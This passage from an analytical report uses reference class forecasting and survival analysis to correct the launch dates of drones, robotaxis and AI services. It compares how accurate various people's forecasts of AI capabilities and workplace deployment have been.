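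There is less evidence that the method works for schedules. Park notes that Britain's transport department applied it only to costs. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management*, tested it on real projects and found that it forecast both cost and time better than two standard techniques. Cantarelli and colleagues add that it did so only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

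### Unfinished and cancelled programs

Four of the 11 schedule ratios in the previous section are for events that haven't happened yet. The median is 2.2 without them and about 2.0 if they are counted at the ratios they have reached so far. Both figures are too low because the unfinished programs are still getting later.

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for this problem. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of the study. An unfinished case counts for as long as it was observed, then leaves the count without being recorded as an ending. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022) applies these methods to software projects. About 62 percent of the projects had no observed ending, so discarding those would have wasted most of the data.

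The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the usual way to do the calculation. *Too much information* (2022), a study of programs that solve logic problems, uses it for runs that the researchers stopped early. In its notation, the share of cases still unfinished at time *t* is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every finishing time tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of cases that finished at tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before. In the table below, the schedule ratio takes the place of time.

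| Schedule ratio | Case | Finished? | Cases left just before | Share unfinished afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | CCA production decision | Yes | 11 | 91% |
| 1.13 | Drone Dominance | No | 10 | 91% |
| 1.3 | First flights of both CCAs | Yes | 9 | 81% |
| 1.39 | MQ-25 | No | 8 | 81% |
| 1.95 | Amazon drone delivery | Yes | 7 | 69% |
| 2.04 | All five Orcas | No | 6 | 69% |
| 2.2 | Cruise | Yes | 5 | 55% |
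| 2.4 | Tesla in Austin | Yes | 4 | 42% |
| 3.3 | Waymo | Yes | 3 | 28% |
| 3.7 | Proposed drone rule | Yes | 2 | 14% |
| 15 | Musk's July 2020 forecast | No | 1 | 14% |

For example, Cruise was one of five cases left when it finished, so the earlier 69 percent fell by a fifth, to 55 percent. The MQ-25 and Orca appear at the ratios they had reached by December 2026, because the Navy's expected dates are forecasts. Amazon appears at the middle of its range, but any value in it gives the same median.

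The median ratio is 2.4, where the share unfinished first falls below half. That share first falls below 20 percent at a ratio of 3.7. Excluding the four unfinished cases would lower these ratios to 2.2 and 3.3.

The calculation assumes that cases drop out for reasons unrelated to how they were going. That is reasonable for Drone Dominance, which drops out at 1.13 only because the latest published count is from August. It is not reasonable for cancelled programs, since officials often cancel the ones in trouble. *Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) warns that no statistical test can prove or rule out the assumption. It also reports that almost half of the Kaplan–Meier analyses in medical journals are open to bias from competing risks, which are events that prevent the outcome under study, as cancellation prevents delivery.

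Counting a cancelled program as one that never arrives is safer for someone who needs the system. Adding the Navy's large surface vessel in this way leaves the median at 2.4, but the share that finishes never rises above 76 percent, so there is no date by which the reader can be 80 percent sure of delivery. Officials cancelled almost a fifth of the American weapon programs that McNicol counted, so for programs like those, the chance of delivery by even a very late date could be little more than 80 percent.

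### A service promised in 12 months

Suppose a company announces in December 2026 that it will open a driverless or AI service in December 2027. If the 11 cases are a fair guide, the median opening date is 12 × 2.4 = 29 months away, in May 2029. The service has an 80 percent chance of opening within 12 × 3.7 = 44 months, by August 2030. Only one of the 11 forecasts was met, so the chance of opening by December 2027 is about 9 percent. These figures assume the company doesn't cancel the service.

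The reader can update the forecast as time passes. If December 2027 arrives without a launch, the table implies an 11 to 24 percent chance that the service will open within the following year, depending on where Amazon falls in its range.

The corrected forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a report for Britain's transport department, measures the delays of information technology projects from the decision to go ahead until they open. The table compares these delays with those of the 11 cases and of the five company launches among them (Amazon, Cruise, Waymo and Musk's two forecasts).

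| Class | Cases | Median date | 80 percent date | Chance of opening by December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the forecasts above | 11 | May 2029 | August 2030 | 9% |
| Company launches only | 5 | May 2029 | April 2030 | None of the five was on time |
| UK information technology projects | 36 | June 2028 | May 2029 | About 20% |
| Information technology projects worldwide | 1,318 | December 2027 | July 2028 | About 50% |

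The company's announcement is the same in every row, but the median varies by 17 months and the chance of an on-time launch varies more than fivefold. The largest class isn't necessarily the best, because it covers many kinds of computer systems, most of them much more familiar than a driverless car. The company launches are the closest match for a first driverless service, while the technology projects are probably a better guide for an AI product that a company adds to software its customers already use.

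A narrower reference class contains more similar projects, but fewer of them. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes projects similar. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, forecasts in that study became more accurate as the projects in a class shared more properties, but less reliable as the class shrank.

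Forecasters may also be tempted to choose a class that gives the answer they want, or to argue that a new project is better than its class. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) notes that the method assumes a project will do no better or worse than past ones, and that adjusting for differences can bring the bias back. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) would allow a smaller correction only if objective evidence supports it. For a robotaxi company, such evidence might be months of driverless trips in the same city, but not a promise that its software is different.

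### How the multipliers can mislead

The transport department's report describes 20 to 30 similar projects as enough for useful conclusions, and there are only 11 cases here. Even if they were a random sample, which they aren't, one success in 11 means the true chance of an on-time launch could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 41 percent. Some cases are also related, since two are Musk's forecasts and two concern the same Air Force drones.

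Some forecasts already allow for delay. The Air Force, for example, gave both a summer date and a year-end date for the first flights of its drone wingmen. Multiplying the time until the year-end date by 2.4 would have corrected for delay twice. Analysts avoid this double-counting with costs by removing safety margins from estimates before measuring overruns, but companies rarely say how much margin a launch date contains. Past delays don't prove that a forecaster has learned to allow for them. The Navy's revised MQ-25 dates were proportionally almost as optimistic as the original.

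Cantarelli and colleagues cite studies warning that project sponsors may instead lower their estimates if they know that officials will raise them. Park mentions a related worry that managers will spend a larger budget because it is available. Neither problem arises when a reader privately corrects a company's date.

Multiplying may also be the wrong kind of correction, because a permit or a safety review can take a year whether the original forecast was for six months or six years. The alternative is to add the past slip, which had a median of 30 months for the five company launches. Adding that to a 12-month forecast gives 42 months, while multiplying gives 29. For a five-year forecast, adding gives 90 months and multiplying gives 144. The MQ-25's steady proportional errors favor multiplying, but Musk's ratios are huge mainly because his forecasts were so short. Both dates are worth calculating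 when a new forecast is much shorter or longer than those in the class.

The most serious doubt is whether lessons from hardware apply to software. An AI service doesn't need the batteries and pressure vessels that delayed Orca. According to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, correcting forecasts with past projects doesn't work for nuclear plants if their designs are radically different. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them, though he accepts that good comparisons are harder to find when the technology itself is new. For fusion power plants, researchers have proposed choosing past projects that were equally novel and complex instead of ones that made the same product. For AI services, that would favor the first robotaxis over submarines, because robotaxi companies also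 had to make unreliable software safe enough for the public.

### Adding the forecaster's own record

A company's own record can be better evidence than other companies' projects, but it is usually short. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a way to combine an estimate for a specific project with the results of similar past projects. The forecaster first judges where the new project would fall among the past ones, then moves that judgment toward their average, because the initial judgment will probably be too optimistic.

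The same principle works for the chance of meeting a date. Treat the class as if it were a small number of extra forecasts by the same company, then add the company's real ones:

Chance = (weight × class rate + company's successes) ÷ (weight + company's forecasts)

Suppose the class's on-time rate gets the weight of five forecasts. Waymo kept all seven of its firm city dates, and the other ten cases in the class had an on-time rate of 10 percent. Waymo's chance of keeping another firm city date is therefore (5 × 0.10 + 7) ÷ 12, or about 63 percent. Two of Musk's 19 within-a-year forecasts came true, and the nine cases in the class that aren't his had a rate of 11 percent, so the chance for his next one is (5 × 0.11 + 2) ÷ 24, or about 11 percent. A company with no record gets the class rate of 9 percent. The first two calculations leave each forecaster's own cases out of the class so that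 they don't count twice.

The weight of five is a judgment. With a weight of 20, Waymo's chance falls to 33 percent, while Musk's stays at about 11 because his record is close to that of the class. A low weight makes sense when forecasters differ greatly, as they do here. The record must also cover the same kind of event. Waymo's seven cities are good evidence about an eighth, but much weaker evidence about a service it has never offered.

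Ratios can be combined in a similar way. If a company's three past launches had a typical ratio of 1.2 and the class median is 2.4, the equally weighted combination is the square root of their product, or 1.7. The 12-month promise then becomes about 20 months. Bordley (2014), one of the studies that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed, combined a reference class with a model's forecast and got smaller errors than with either alone, although the test used simulated decisions instead of real projects.

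## What has happened to forecasts about AI

The previous section's multipliers come from forecasts about vehicles and vehicle rules. Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions, some too late and some too early. Outside forecasters mostly expected AI to gain abilities later than it did. Leaders of AI companies expected those abilities somewhat too soon, and several of the dates they gave for AI taking over work have passed without that happening.

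### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on long-term dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were either experts in those subjects or superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

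The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
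| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. All four results came from large language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

The participants were too optimistic about green technology, so general caution alone does not explain why they underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, a quantity ratio of about 0.03 or less. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 1.7 times the superforecasters' estimate and 2.1 times the experts'. These misses resemble those of the drone programs. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both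 AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology.

The two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants didn't beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or a rule that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear link to their views on the risks by 2100, so being right about 2025 does little to show whose longer forecasts to trust.

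### Later surveys

The Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and strong forecasters. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the panel expected AI to have more impact in 2040 than it had expected nine months earlier. Unbiased forecasters should revise up about as often as down, so one upward revision is weak evidence of bias, but it fits the tournament's finding that forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

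One AI capability forecast has reached its target date unusually early. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a 2025 disagreement over when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two. In February 2026 the timing was still in dispute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views on when AI would beat the Institute's test.

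*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI agents and skilled human forecasters on that test. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that AI could not compete. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate contest in which a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI entrant individually, so it is fair to say that AI has matched the professionals but not passed them. Cowen was right, and Silver's schedule ratio is about 0.1 or less.

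Forecasters who already expected fast progress did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter whose readers are mostly interested in AI safety. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column of the table is the actual gain divided by the forecast gain, similar to a quantity ratio.

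| Test | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

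The median gain ratio was 1.06, while the median quantity ratio for the programs in earlier sections was at most 0.45. The largest error was on hacking. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. The forecasts looked only a year ahead, and the respondents were enthusiasts, so the survey doesn't show that people in general can predict AI well.

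### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a schedule ratio of 1.5. Its August 2026 update raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. The scenario was therefore too early, like the drone and robotaxi forecasts, but by much less.

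The grade depends partly on the authors' choices. In the first grading, they preferred to average by category because almost half of the predictions concerned computing power. This gave 65 percent, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75 percent. They also had to choose which version of their prediction to grade for the length of coding tasks that AI can finish 80 percent of the time. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of their model's central path but only 0.66 times the pace of the path on their published graph, which contained an error.

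Some predictions in *AI 2027* were far off. It predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. By August 2026 its authors also conceded that China had not merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by then. An outside count, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track in April 2026, and nine as not yet testable.

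The forecasters also keep moving their own dates. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of them, moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Since August, the group has forecast how AI would develop if progress were as fast as technically feasible. These forecasts are harder to score because, if governments or companies slow AI development, nobody will be able to tell whether a missed date means the forecast was wrong.

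### Mathematics in 2026

Harder results soon made the 2025 olympiad gold look minor. Patel (2026) traces the progress in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Models struggled with four-digit addition in 2023 and with high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and then, in 88 hours, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that a mathematics institute chose in 2000 as among the hardest in the field.

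Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, was among those taken by surprise. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) gave a "moderately bearish" short-term outlook. Even people building the systems had been too cautious. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, spoke of never wanting to "underestimate the AI" again (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*).

Mathematics is an unusually favorable field for AI because computers can check proofs. A system that finds a correct proof once in a hundred attempts is still useful, since the checker rejects the other 99, whereas a driverless car that makes one safe trip in a hundred is useless. Progress in mathematics therefore shows that capability can improve much faster than forecast, but not that reliability has improved at the same rate.

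### Who was too early

The heads of AI companies predicted new capabilities slightly too early, while almost everyone else predicted them too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the company heads predicted for six months' time arrived in six to 18 months. That is a schedule ratio of between 1 and 3, compared with 2.2 to 3.3 for the robotaxi companies' first launches.

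Progress was very fast during Todd's 18 months, so the same comparison over an earlier period might look different. But the pattern matches the cases in earlier sections, where forecasts by makers and buyers were mostly too early and forecasts by outsiders were sometimes far too late. Most of the drone forecasts came from the buyer or the maker, so part of the difference between AI forecasts and drone forecasts comes from who made them.

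Success rates for AI predictions are quite different depending on which predictions are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own forecasts for the coming year. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks only the most prominent public predictions. It had settled five by September 2026, and only the forecast of the olympiad gold came true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

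### Forecasts of AI at work

The other three failures on the Ledger's list are forecasts of deployment. The table lists them with forecasts of revenue and public attention. "Annualized revenue" means a company's current rate of sales extended over a full year.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will beat radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them (Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer) | 2016 | 2021 | Missed |
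| AI agents may "join the workforce" (Sam Altman, head of OpenAI) | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Coding agents spread, others barely did |
| AI writes 90 percent of code (Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed for software in general |
| General-purpose AI agents struggle to win many users (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | End of 2025 | About $20 billion |
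| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reach $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | Around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| 2 percent of Americans name technology as the top national problem (AI Digest survey) | Around the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | About 0.6 percent |

Altman's forecast is hard to score because it is hedged with "may" and because "join the workforce" has no clear test. Agents for everyday errands, such as booking a trip, found few users in 2025, but coding agents did much better. By September 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

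The other half of Altman's forecast was that companies would produce more, which sales of coding agents don't show. In a randomized trial by METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, programmers on open-source projects took longer to finish their tasks when they used early-2025 AI tools. By November 2026 METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. If that counts as agents changing a company's output, the forecast came true at one company with a schedule ratio of at most 1.8. Anthropic makes the agents, so it is probably among the first firms to benefit from them.

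Amodei's forecast did not specify whose code AI would write. It was wrong for software in general, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Writing code is only part of the work at those companies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. By that measure, people were still leading almost three-quarters of the work.

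Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary widely with the method. Anthropic's staff said in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast, while a METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo settled on a twofold speedup. These differences make forecasts about AI's effect on work hard to score.

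Hinton's forecast was wrong mainly about what a radiologist's job involves. AI has learned to read scans well, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Other work has a similar gap between task and job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems still can't do the job of a video editor, and that AI is worse than people at almost everything.

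Revenue is the clearest case of deployment beating the forecasts. The survey's respondents were among the most optimistic people about AI, but they expected only about half of the sales that happened. Some of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion and the high end of the growth respondents expected, the forecast would have been $19.2 billion, or three times the starting figure. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in a year.

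Revenue measures what customers pay, not how much their work has changed. A company can buy AI subscriptions for all its staff in a week and take years to reorganize its work around them. Similarly, the border agency in an earlier section had its drones but flew them for only about a fifth of the planned hours.

### Why AI might follow the same pattern

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, gave the best-known argument for the comparison in an October 2025 interview with Patel. Around 2014 he rode in an early Waymo car that drove perfectly, but Waymo did not open driverless rides to the public until about six years later. Karpathy calls the work in between a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, a system that works 99 percent of the time has two, and "every single nine is the same amount of work." He guessed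 that Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

Each extra nine of reliability matters even more for AI agents that carry out long tasks. If an agent must get 20 steps right and each works 90 percent of the time, it will finish the whole task about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish 82 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 98 percent. A demonstration can succeed at 90 percent per step, but a business that has to pay for each failure may need 99.9 percent.

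Karpathy limits the argument to work in which failures have serious consequences. That includes much professional software, since one bug can expose the personal data of millions of people, but not casual programming. The argument is also weaker when a person or a program can easily check the result, as in mathematics.

The other main argument is that organizations change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They don't treat such limits as permanent, and want researchers to study how to make trials faster.

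An earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it considers "normal" technologies even though they changed the economy enormously. In the 2026 article, Kapoor and colleagues add that AI has improved much faster at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. The rejections support their view, although the olympiad question shows how quickly a low estimate of AI's abilities can go out of date.

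### Why AI might be different

Much of the trouble described in earlier sections came from parts and production, which delayed the MQ-25 and Orca and held back Drone Dominance. A purely digital service should avoid those delays because software needs no shipyard, pressure vessel or motor factory. A company that finishes an AI model can offer it to every customer the same day, limited mainly by its supply of computers.

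However, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is also software that the company can send to millions of cars overnight, and Musk's dates for it failed in eight different years. Instant copying helps only once the software is good enough to use. Software also delayed Replicator and one of the Air Force's drone wingmen, so the programs in earlier sections give no reason to think software will be ready on time.

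Patel argues that AI will speed up its own development. The evidence includes METR's findings at Anthropic and OpenAI's report that its researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 during the summer of 2026. Patel thinks AI research is like the mathematics at which models already excel, because researchers can measure whether a new method works. AI could therefore match the best human researchers within a couple of years. Patel expects the resulting research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030.

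Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the hard work. Patel replied that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more skeptical of the feedback loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself explosively using a roughly fixed supply of computers and data, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

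Because both forecasters give probabilities, the outcome will be modest evidence of whose estimate was better. If the explosion happens, the result will favor Kokotajlo's estimate over a 20 percent one by a factor of at least 2.5. If it doesn't, the result will favor Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6.

The main disagreement about deployment dates is over how much of the usual delay faster research can remove. If a driverless service needs 20 months of engineering followed by ten months of permits and trials, AI that doubles the speed of engineering cuts the total from 30 months to 20. Even instant engineering would leave the ten months of permits and trials. People who think superintelligent AI would also persuade regulators or replace trials with simulations expect much larger savings. Kapoor and colleagues think this view overlooks how organizations and regulation work.

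### Four kinds of deployment

The past programs resemble some uses of AI much more than others. The table sorts deployments by what remains to be done once the AI works in tests.

| Kind of deployment | What remains to be done | Closest past cases | Likely error in companies' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software release | Safety testing and computing capacity | Earlier AI forecasts | Slightly too early |
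| Use inside firms | Connecting systems, checking results and changing jobs | Computer projects, border drones | Too early for changes in work, possibly too low for sales |
| Safety-critical use | Handling rare failures and getting permits | Waymo, Cruise, Tesla | Too early, often by a factor of two or more |
| Physical robots | The same, plus factories, parts and repairs | Orca, Drone Dominance, Jaguar's cars for Waymo | Too early, and too many units |

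Software releases differ most from the earlier cases. A chatbot or coding assistant can be useful despite frequent mistakes, because its users can ignore a bad answer. For an ordinary model release, Todd's ratio of 1 to 3 is a better starting point than the record of submarines. An outsider's forecast may need to be moved earlier instead of later, since superforecasters have mostly expected AI's abilities to arrive later than they did.

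AI use inside firms needs two forecasts, one for sales and one for changes in how people work. Sales can grow as fast as customers can sign up, and even enthusiasts underestimated them in 2025. Changes in how people work depend on things the AI company doesn't control, such as whether the customer's records are in order and who takes the blame for a mistake. The closest match for these changes is past computer projects, one of the reference classes in the previous section. A firm that sells its own AI can predict when the product will be released with much more confidence than when its customers will become more productive.

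Safety-critical uses, such as driving or running a power grid, are the most like the robotaxi cases. A single failure can injure people, so the final improvements in reliability take up much of the schedule, and a regulator can stop the service in a day, as happened to Cruise. AI that gives medical advice falls between these uses and ordinary software. It is closer to ordinary software if a doctor checks each answer, but if it treats patients alone, it faces the same problem as a car without a safety driver. Companies may therefore meet their launch dates by keeping a person in charge and take years longer to remove that person, as Waymo did.

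Physical robots combine the difficulties of driverless cars with those of manufacturing, so forecasts of when they will arrive and how many will be built both need a large correction. Brooks predicts that the hands of robots in regular use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and that walking humanoid robots will be unsafe close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Both could be right, because a laundry-folding robot in a laboratory would satisfy Erdil's forecast, but only widespread use of dexterous robots would prove Brooks wrong.
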